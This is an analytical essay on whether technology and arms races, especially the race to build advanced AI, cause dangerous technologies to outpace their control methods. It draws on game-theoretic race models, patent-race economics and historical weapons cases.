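# Do arms races cause dangerous technologies to be developed faster than methods of controlling them?

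## What the question asks and what would answer it

In a technology race, two or more parties each try to develop a technology sooner or better than the others, and each gains from being ahead. In an arms race, states compete for military power, each building up in response to the other. The classic cases are the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Critics often say that such races hurry dangerous technologies into use while methods of controlling them fall behind. Control methods here are anything that keeps a technology from doing unintended or unauthorised harm, such as safety devices, tests, protective equipment, rules and treaties. For artificial intelligence (AI), they include alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

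AI has made this charge against arms races a practical concern. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage. Their position assumes that without rivals, each company would move more slowly and control its systems better. That causal claim may be true, but agreement among the competitors does not establish it.

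### Three links in the claim

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states the claim in full. It argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, would probably leave less time to solve the alignment problem and draw resources away from safety research. The race could also encourage programmers to loosen the restraints on their systems. Each of these effects can occur without the others.

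The speed link, the idea that rivalry makes a technology arrive earlier, is less obvious than it sounds. Rivals may spend more and work longer hours, but they also hide results from each other and so duplicate work. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) note in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that competition can stimulate innovation under some conditions and weaken the incentive to innovate under others. Economists describe the pattern as an inverted U, in which innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls.

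The control link is the claim that rivalry makes work on control methods slower or poorer, for instance when a company moves engineers from testing to product development. It fails if rivalry attracts enough new money for both development and control work to grow, or if the rivals compete on safety. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls competition on safety a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. He reports that those companies then almost always took more interest in the practice. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, but he also concedes that the effect works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

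The deployment link concerns control methods that already exist. A developer may skip a test that is ready to use because it takes a month and a competitor is about to launch. This can happen even when research on control proceeds at full speed. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a closely related choice, whether states deploy a technology before they have learned to minimise its risks. In the model, the party that is behind cuts corners when it is bitterly opposed to the leader and close to it in capability.

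### The control gap

The control gap is the time between a technology coming into use and adequate control methods doing so. Suppose that without a race, a technology takes 10 years to come into use and its control methods take 12, so the gap is 2 years. With a race, the technology takes 6 years. Whether the gap grows or shrinks then depends on how long the control methods take with a race.

| | Technology in use | Adequate control in use | Control gap |
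|---|---|---|---|
| No race | year 10 | year 12 | 2 years |
| Race, control speeds up less than the technology | year 6 | year 9 | 3 years |
| Race, control speeds up more than the technology | year 6 | year 7 | 1 year |

Both races bring control methods into use years earlier than they would have arrived otherwise, but one still leaves people living with an uncontrolled technology for longer. If a race brings the technology forward by *a* years and its control by *b* years, the gap between them changes by *a* − *b* years. In one race the gap is a year longer (4 − 3), and in the other it is a year shorter (4 − 5). Evidence that a race sped up a technology is therefore not enough on its own, nor is evidence that safety research flourished during it. Slow deployment of control methods can also widen the gap. The methods might be ready in year 7 but go unused until year 9 because no developer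 will accept the delay of fitting them.

The two dates also depend on each other, since some control research can start only once the technology exists. Amodei argued in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that slowing AI in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive to any significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought, researchers could learn a lot from the models, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues more generally that each generation of systems has to leave enough time to make the next one safe, even if AI does most of the safety work.

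In the worked example, if control research can't start until the technology exists and then takes two years, a race that brings the technology forward from year 10 to year 6 also brings its control forward, to year 8, and the gap stays at two years. A three-year gap would mean that rivalry had made the research take a year longer. In practice, some of the research can begin before the technology exists, on theory or weaker precursors, and the race leaves four fewer years for that early work.

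An advantage of measuring the gap in years rather than in capability is that years are an agreed unit. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a "capability-control gap" as the capabilities of AI systems minus society's capacity to control them, and warn that neither quantity has an agreed scale. They add that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, and that an unchanged gap may already be unsafe. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose capability grows by one unit a year and control trails by two years, so that control is two units behind. If a race triples the rate of growth and halves the delay, the gap shrinks to one year but grows to three units.

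The danger of a gap also depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 2 per cent a year, a three-year gap carries about a 6 per cent chance of disaster. At 10 per cent a year, a one-year gap carries a 10 per cent chance, so a race that shortened the gap could still be more dangerous if it raised the hazard rate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms. The hazard rate in the model is zero until the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold, then rises or stays the same as that firm moves further ahead of the threshold.

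### Speed and sequence

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a respectable argument that faster progress makes people safer. In its model, large organisations defend with the newest science and small ones attack with the science of *T* years ago. When science grows at a rate *g*, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability is therefore proportional to (1 + *g*) to the power *T*. With a delay of 20 years, the newest science is 22 per cent ahead of what small organisations can use if growth is 1 per cent a year, and 81 per cent ahead if growth is 3 per cent. The result holds even if science yields far more offensive than defensive technology, but it depends on the danger coming from those who lag. In an arms race the danger may come from the leaders, and the formula then gives no reason to think that faster progress makes people safer.

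In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed delaying dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others, and called this policy differential technological development. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons. Bostrom also favoured getting superintelligence early because he thought it could help with other dangers, so the policy does not always mean being cautious.

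Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, adapt the idea to synthetic biology and AI. They argue that it works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can change its timing relative to other technologies, and they think both are sometimes possible. Rivalry most directly affects the ability to change the timing. A government that delays a dangerous technology at home gains little safety if a less scrupulous government continues to develop it, as Bostrom had already pointed out about national bans.

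### The comparison with a world without the rivalry

Every quantity in the worked example is the difference between what happened to a technology and what would have happened to it without the rivalry, an unobserved alternative called the counterfactual. James Fearon (1991) observed in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that political scientists routinely test causal claims by imagining a case without the supposed cause, though he found the standing of this procedure unclear. Ragin and Sonnett (2004) explain in *Between Complexity and Parsimony* that researchers still need it because, when something has happened only a few times, they have to compare real cases with hypothetical ones.

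A counterfactual is more credible when it changes little and looks only a short way ahead. Removing one rival weapons programme from a war, for example, is a smaller change than removing the war. The analyst also has to decide whether to remove the rival or a government's belief that it has one, because a government that wrongly believes it has a rival will still hurry. Races and rapid progress can also appear together even if the races don't speed up the progress, because a technology that is about to become feasible attracts competitors.

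A long control gap may have causes other than rivalry, since the technology may have been hard to control anyway. *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates a dilemma that David Collingridge described decades ago: early on, people know too little about a technology's effects to manage them, and by the time they know enough, groups with an interest in the technology obstruct control. The dilemma can arise without a race, so if it explains the gap, similar gaps should appear in technologies that had only one developer.

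Bureaucracies are another possible cause. An armed service or a company may resist a control method because it costs money or threatens a schedule. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, during which four crashes killed 30 servicemembers. Under schedule pressure, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 of them. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and Scharre mentions no foreign competitor in his account of the programme. Organisations can also drift into danger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI companies to the American space agency NASA and argues that each generation of systems that causes no catastrophe makes stricter standards harder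 to argue for. But the paper also lists pressure to be first as one of the causes, so it is hard to treat drift and rivalry as alternative explanations.

Secrecy raises the same difficulty. If officials hid a danger, people who might have devised ways to control it didn't know that controls were needed. Whether this counts against the claim depends on why the officials kept the secret. An agency that hides a danger to avoid embarrassment would do so even without a rival, but secrecy meant to protect a lead is a harm caused by the rivalry and would end without it.

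### Companies and states

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two companies are racing, which means developing a dangerous technology as fast as they can, regardless of the state of control methods. A company that slows down alone loses customers, and the danger remains because the other carries on. Both may therefore keep racing even though both would be better off pacing, which means holding development back so that control methods can keep up. The same situation can have a second equilibrium, in which each company paces because the other does. If racing is an equilibrium, that explains why it persists, but it does not mean that racing is inevitable or that a lone developer would have been careful.

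Companies usually operate under a government that can change their incentives. Scharre gives the example of stock exchanges, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes and regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. States have no such authority over them and must agree on restraint among themselves. However, Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult without government support, an obstacle that two governments negotiating a treaty do not face.

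Companies and states also have different stakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which gives companies too little reason to prevent them, and that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster ones. A state bears more of the harm to its own population, but it may also fear defeat, and officials who find lagging behind unacceptable could tolerate a risk that no company would defend in public. Scharre writes that armed forces want weapons that work under harsh conditions but accept fatal accidents as part of preparing for war. Analysts dispute whether military competition in AI is an arms race, but the pressure to skip tests is the same whether or not the term applies.

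### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models can establish what follows from a set of assumptions, so it helps to check which assumption produces the result. Fudenberg and Koh assume that their safety threshold advances at a fixed speed, so their model can explain when firms run ahead of control methods but cannot test whether rivalry slows work on those methods. In another model, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. That model assumes a fixed pool of resources, so more for speed must mean less for safety, and it excludes the possibility that rivalry attracts new money for both.

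Experiments come closest to observing the counterfactual, because an experimenter can change the competition and leave everything else the same. Fernández Domingos and Han paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Such a game can show how people take risks when they are ahead or behind. It shows little about how long invention takes, because players don't have to invent a control method. Their losses are also trivial compared with those of a government or a large company.

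Records of scientists competing for the same discovery, or companies competing for the same market, include enough cases for statistical analysis. Researchers can use them to measure the speed and quality of the work directly. But the most promising problems attract the most rivals, so contested projects differ from uncontested ones before the race begins. Also, few of these projects could cause a catastrophe.

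The history of weapons programmes involves the kind of dangerous technology the question is about, and the archives contain officials' own reasons for what they did. But there are very few cases. Two programmes that differ in rivalry usually differ in many other ways, and those differences can't average out when the comparison has only one programme on each side. Dates are the most reliable part of this evidence. Historians can often establish when a weapon entered service and when its safety device did, but they must then argue about why the gap was so long.

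The conduct of AI companies and armed forces is the most current evidence and the hardest to interpret, because the outcomes are not yet known and most accounts come from participants. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but there is little evidence of how well these work in the long run. A chief executive who says that competition forces the pace may be sincere, but also has an interest in saying so. Release dates, testing times and staff numbers are better evidence where companies disclose them, particularly if they change soon after a rival's launch.

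## Models in which developers trade safety for speed

Economists studied how rivalry changes the date of an invention long before anyone modelled a race for AI. In their models of patent races, several firms spend money on research and only the first to succeed earns a reward. Each firm has a hazard rate of success, which rises with its spending. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.1 a year takes 10 years on average to succeed. If a second firm has the same rate, and its luck is independent of the first firm's, their combined rate is 0.2 and the first success comes after 5 years on average, even if neither firm spends more.

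Firms spend more or less on research when a rival appears, depending on how they pay for it. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm commits its whole budget at the start. A rival then lowers the chance that the money pays off, so each firm spends less, but the first success still comes earlier. In the example, if both firms cut back until their hazard rates were 0.08, the average wait would be 6.25 years. They would have to halve their rates to cancel the gain from adding a second firm.

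Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation of Loury's model under the same title, let firms pay as they go and stop when anyone wins. A firm's expected profit is then

(*Vh* − *x*) / (*a* + *h* + *r*) − *F*

where *V* is the value of the prize, *h* the firm's own hazard rate, *x* its yearly spending, *a* the combined hazard rate of its rivals, *r* the interest rate and *F* the cost of entering. Faster rivals (a higher *a*) shorten the period for which the firm expects to pay, as well as lowering its chance of winning, and on balance the firm spends more. If each firm in the example went up to a rate of 0.12, the wait would fall to just over 4 years.

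The drop from 10 years to 5 also assumes that each firm's luck is independent of the other's. If both firms are waiting for the same missing discovery, the second adds little speed. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, found that fewer firms stay active as their luck becomes more closely correlated. A single developer could also have cut the time to 5 years by funding two independent teams. Part of the speed-up in these models therefore comes from doing more research, and rivalry causes that part only if a lone developer would not have funded the second team.

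### Laggards who give up

If the hazard rate is constant, no firm can be ahead, because one that has worked for nine years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) instead models two players who advance towards a finishing line, each responding to the other's moves. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Once one player is far enough ahead, the other gives up. Competition may affect the winner's behaviour in the first stage of the race but not after that. The lead required depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficient its research is. In this model, a rival that is far behind does not speed up the technology.

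This result depends on certainty about what effort will achieve. In another of Vickers's models, progress at each stage depends partly on luck. Players compete hard when they are close, and both reduce their efforts markedly once one gets ahead, though neither stops. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, also found the highest effort among tied players in a laboratory experiment. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a tiny lead can keep a follower out of a race altogether, but competition can become vigorous again if the follower could leapfrog the leader. In Andrews's (2016) model in *Two Ways to the Top*, a follower that falls far enough behind switches to a "crazy" technology, which will probably fail but costs no more for a firm that is far behind. Falling behind can therefore make a developer gamble instead of giving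 up, which matters a great deal if the gamble endangers others.

Data on whole industries also show that competition can either increase or reduce innovation. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and measured competition by how thin profit margins were. Patenting followed the inverted U mentioned earlier, peaking where margins were about 5 per cent of sales. Innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, so they used privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority to isolate the effect of competition, and found the same shape.

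Their explanation is that a firm's incentive to innovate is its profit afterwards minus its profit before. If two firms have equal technology, tougher competition cuts their current profit, so each has more to gain from getting ahead. A laggard already makes little profit, so tougher competition mainly shrinks its reward for catching up. Fierce competition also leaves more industries with a clear leader and laggard, so the discouraging effect on laggards eventually outweighs the encouraging effect on evenly matched firms. The study used patent counts, which measure how much firms invent rather than how soon a particular invention arrives, and it covered ordinary industries such as steel, textiles and cars. It is still good evidence against a general rule that more competition means faster progress.

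### How a lead turns into safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the possibility of disaster, which none of the models above includes. In it, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so any increase in safety reduces its progress by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its project then succeeds with probability *s* or causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

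Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities and that the best team is ahead of the second by a lead of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can do one of two things:

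- It can accept defeat. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and that success is worth 1 − *e* to the laggard, so defeat is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth almost *s* − Δ.

The laggard accepts defeat if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it sets its safety at Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, or at 1 if the lead exceeds the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give this result for the case of public information.

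With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The laggard could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would be worth less to it than the 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) it expects from losing. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The leader would choose complete safety only with a lead of at least 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. A team without rivals would always choose complete safety, so in this model rivalry causes all of the risk.

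The scores determine who finishes first but not when, so the model cannot show how many years a race saves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar set-up, defines capability as how quickly a firm could develop AI if it took no precautions. If capability means the same here, the leader with enmity 0.5 gives up 0.6 of safety and gains 0.6 of speed, so the technology arrives earlier and is more dangerous.

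### What developers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less. They assumed each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. If no team knows even its own capability, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, which is μ/(*en*) or 1, whichever is smaller. The formula includes the number of teams because a team that cuts safety suffers from it only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take more risks than strong teams. The table applies the formulas for all three cases to capabilities between 0 and 2.

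| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. Publishing everyone's capability never makes them safer in these examples, but it can when capability matters less. For two teams with capabilities between 0 and 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if all capabilities are public.

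*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states, because the better team does not always win. A parameter called decisiveness sets how strongly a lead in performance, meaning capability minus safety, raises the chance of winning. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/*e* again. When decisiveness is low, a state gains little by reducing safety, so both states are more careful.

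Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect is stronger only if decisiveness, the degree to which a performance lead determines who wins, is high. In one example, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, revealing capabilities becomes more dangerous than keeping them secret once decisiveness exceeds about 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 per cent chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, so basing a policy of openness or secrecy on this result would be risky.

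They illustrate the private-information case with American long-range missiles. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that it was far behind. By 1961, when the US government learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Evidently a government can race hard because it wrongly believes its rival is ahead. But the example is a weak test of the model, because it includes no measure of the missiles' safety and because the American arsenal grew from 40 to more than 1,000 between 1961 and 1965, after the mistake had come to light.

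### Months of delay

Estimates of how much time a race saves depend on assumptions about how fast research and safety work proceed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and safety knowledge grows at a constant rate per month. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that binds all three and maximises their joint value, they take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

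The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The model's results are the comparison with a common rule and the explanation of the difference. The laboratories hurry for two reasons. They compete for commercial leadership, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. Each laboratory also counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, since a catastrophe would ruin all three. Both reasons are needed to produce the full race. Without the contest for leadership, the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent. If the contest remained but each laboratory counted all the danger from its own research, the chance would be 33 per cent.

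In this model, rivalry reduces the time available for safety research but not its share, which is fixed at 5 per cent. After 18 months, safety knowledge has cut the danger at a given level and pace of development to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. After 69 months, it has cut the danger to less than a three-hundredth. A race can therefore make a technology develop faster than methods of controlling it, even if every safety researcher keeps working at the usual rate. Delay helps only because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. Without that growth, slower development would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow the laboratories down.

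In the model, a race would also end if every laboratory immediately published its findings on capability. None could get ahead, because each laboratory's research would advance all of them equally, and each would choose the same pace as under the common rule. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues studied a different kind of disclosure, in which developers reveal how capable they are but not findings that competitors could use. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

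### Whether more rivals make a race more dangerous

Modellers disagree about how the number of competitors affects risk because they make different assumptions. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams nearly always mean more risk, as the table shows. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With capabilities between 0 and 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to just over 1 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

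*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models laboratories that keep their own computing power when a new one joins. Two laboratories would take about 28 months, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four would take under 15 months, with an 81 per cent chance. These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace of research does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each additional laboratory instead adds its own danger, laboratories may slow down in response to a new rival, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates.

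Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion. In his model, players choose how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions make it more useful in the competition, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. A single developer would be relatively careful. If each player values victory much less than it fears catastrophe, the worst case is two competitors, and adding more makes everyone more cautious. For example, if winning is worth half as much as avoiding the catastrophe, the incentive to loosen restrictions in Polborn's formula is 0.100 times the decisiveness of the contest with two players, 0.095 times with three and 0.043 times with ten.

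The two models differ in who can cause the disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that cuts safety endangers itself only if it wins, which happens less often when it has more rivals. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player can destroy everyone whether or not it wins. Each player therefore faces the full danger of its own recklessness, while a small improvement is less likely to change the winner when there are many players. Polborn's result therefore better fits technologies that are dangerous during development, such as a pathogen that can escape from any laboratory working on it, while the assumption of Armstrong and colleagues fits a technology that becomes dangerous only once completed.

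Adding competitors does not necessarily make a race safer, even on Polborn's assumptions. The player who values victory most determines which levels of restriction can last, and each new entrant might be more reckless than the existing players. It is also always an equilibrium for every player to abandon all restrictions, because one player's caution protects nobody if another player takes no care at all. If a small advantage almost guarantees victory, players abandon their restrictions even if they care very little about the prize.

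Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. The firms share a fixed pool of money and computing power, and each divides its part between speed and safety. In the model, having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

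The model also has a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative, yet firms still race. This can be rational. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the losers, that a catastrophe is worth −2 to everyone, and that AGI causes a catastrophe 40 per cent of the time whoever builds it. Winning is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, losing is worth −0.8, and a firm would rather win. As Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm would suffer from the catastrophe in any case, so it may as well compete. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite expecting a loss.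 It proposes making developers legally liable for harm, which would deter unsafe deployment before a catastrophe happens.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. If the number of firms is above the critical market size, it also makes a catastrophe more likely, but with fewer firms it can make one less likely by leaving room for additional safety work. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore consider consolidation as a remedy, as well as a publicly funded project that puts safety first. They add that a firm may gain by committing to slower development if its rivals believe the commitment and slow down too, a possibility explored more fully in models where competitors respond to each other repeatedly.

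### When a laggard gambles

In the models described so far, developers accept danger because precautions reduce their speed or strength. They may also deploy a technology before they understand it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states with three possible levels of knowledge. In every period, each state has a chance of moving up a level. At the third level, the technology is completely safe. Before that, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Losing the race is bad for a state, but never as bad as a disaster.

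Waiting makes sense for a laggard if its technology is too weak to win or if it can live with a rival's victory. The bitter but capable laggard described earlier deploys at once because it would probably lose if it waited. If it catches up, it can use a weaker version of its improved technology that is as effective as its old technology and much safer. With such a laggard, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader.

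By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that a close race is the most dangerous kind, because they assume that teams do not become safer as they become more capable. Each result may hold for different technologies. If expertise mostly makes a technology more powerful, helping a laggard catch up is probably a mistake. If the same expertise also reveals how to prevent accidents, helping a hostile and capable laggard might reduce the danger. The researchers who built the model doubt that outsiders should usually try to change the gap, and think that reducing enmity may work better. More enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

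The model also contains a case of risk compensation, in which people take more risks because something has become safer. The danger is the chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version. In one example, where enmity is 0.3, both states avoid that version until one has mastered the technology if the danger is above about 20 per cent. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, they use it when they are level, but when one is behind, that state waits. Below 17 per cent, they use it at every stage. Cutting the danger from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make each deployment of the most powerful version safer but a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would reduce the total risk, because the states would already be deploying their most powerful versions whenever they could.

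Bitter enemies tolerate more danger before they hold back, so safety improvements are more likely to reduce the total risk when they compete. Risk compensation is a greater concern between moderate rivals who have been holding back, because making a dangerous weapon slightly safer might remove their main reason for restraint.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories respond to safety improvements by speeding up, but this offsets only part of the benefit. If every laboratory had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, racing laboratories would raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, from 75 to about 54 per cent. If safety research instead produced a quarter more knowledge, the chance would fall to 63 per cent at the old speed, but to only 66 per cent once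 the laboratories sped up. Safety research therefore remains worthwhile. The larger reversal in *Safety Not Guaranteed* arises because states choose among a few distinct versions, and a small improvement can make them switch from one to the next.

### If safety helps a developer win

The link between a small lead and low safety follows from the assumption that precautions slow progress. Changing the score in the model of Armstrong and colleagues from *c* − *s* to *c* − *ts*, where *t* is the progress lost per unit of safety, shows how much depends on this assumption. To overtake, the laggard now has to cut its safety below *s* − Δ/*t*, and the same steps as before give the leader a safety level of Δ/(*te*), or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 if *t* is 1, and 0.4 if *t* is 0.5. If *t* is 0.2, the leader chooses complete safety despite the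 bitter rivalry.

If safety helps a developer win, *t* is negative. Every team then chooses complete safety, and enmity no longer matters. This might happen if unsafe systems fail before they are useful, or if customers and regulators reject them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which developers gain little by taking risks, which is close to lowering *t*. The calculation also shows that a race can be safe even when safety puts developers at a modest disadvantage, if the leader is far enough ahead.

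Other results would still hold after the change. Two independent developers would still succeed sooner on average than one, because that argument does not involve safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, knowledge makes a technology both safer and more effective, but a laggard can still gamble on deploying too early because it cannot wait to learn more. And if control research mainly needs time, a company may sell reliable products while developing their successors faster than anyone can learn to control them.

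Rivalry can improve safety only if a lone developer would have some reason to neglect it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lone developer has no such reason, because it loses nothing by being completely safe. Real precautions take money and staff, so a monopolist might skimp on them. Rivals that won customers by being safer could then end up safer than the monopolist, provided customers could judge safety before they buy. Customers soon notice a product that crashes or gives wrong answers, but they can hardly detect a one per cent chance of a catastrophe, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Competition could therefore make everyday products more reliable while companies still cut back on precautions against rare disasters.

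## Models in which rivals can respond and hold back

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can slow down on condition that the others do. Real rivals can watch each other for months or years. A developer that would not hold back alone might do so if its rival did too, and might start racing again if the rival cheated.

### Building or pausing

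*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, describes the simplest game of this kind, in which two rivals each decide whether to build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If only one builds, it loses control of its AI with probability *q*, and both suffer a disaster, *D*, which is a negative number. Otherwise, the builder gains *W* and its rival loses *W*. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, so the possible gain and loss of *W* cancel out on average, and each has an expected payoff of *qD*.

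Building against a pausing rival is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *q*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the disaster. This is more than the 0 from a joint pause only if

*q* < *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

The cut-off is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The table gives one party's payoffs when *W* is 1 and *D* is −9.

| | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
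|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, its rival pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It pauses, its rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

With a 5 per cent risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by building, whatever its rival does, even though both would rather pause together than build together. With a 20 per cent risk, it is a stag hunt, in which each party does best by doing what its rival does, so both pausing and both building are equilibria.

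The cut-off doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody loses in a joint pause. However, fear of losing does affect how much trust a party needs. In this game, pausing is the better choice only if the party thinks the probability that its rival will pause is at least (1 − *q*)*W*/(*q*|*D*|). That is 44 per cent when *q* is 20 per cent, but 90 per cent when *q* is 11 per cent, just above the cut-off. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the probability required when *q* is 20 per cent would rise from 44 to 62 per cent. Two rivals can therefore be in a stag hunt and still race because they don't trust each other enough.

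Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty would be very unstable because "breakout", in which a country abandons the treaty and races ahead, is too easy. In his view, governments that took AI seriously enough to fear a disaster would also realise that a lead of a few months could bring lasting dominance, so each would be tempted to rush. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but they argue that states that care most about survival have reason to cooperate, because the race itself threatens them with war and loss of control over AI. They see a lack of trust as the obstacle.

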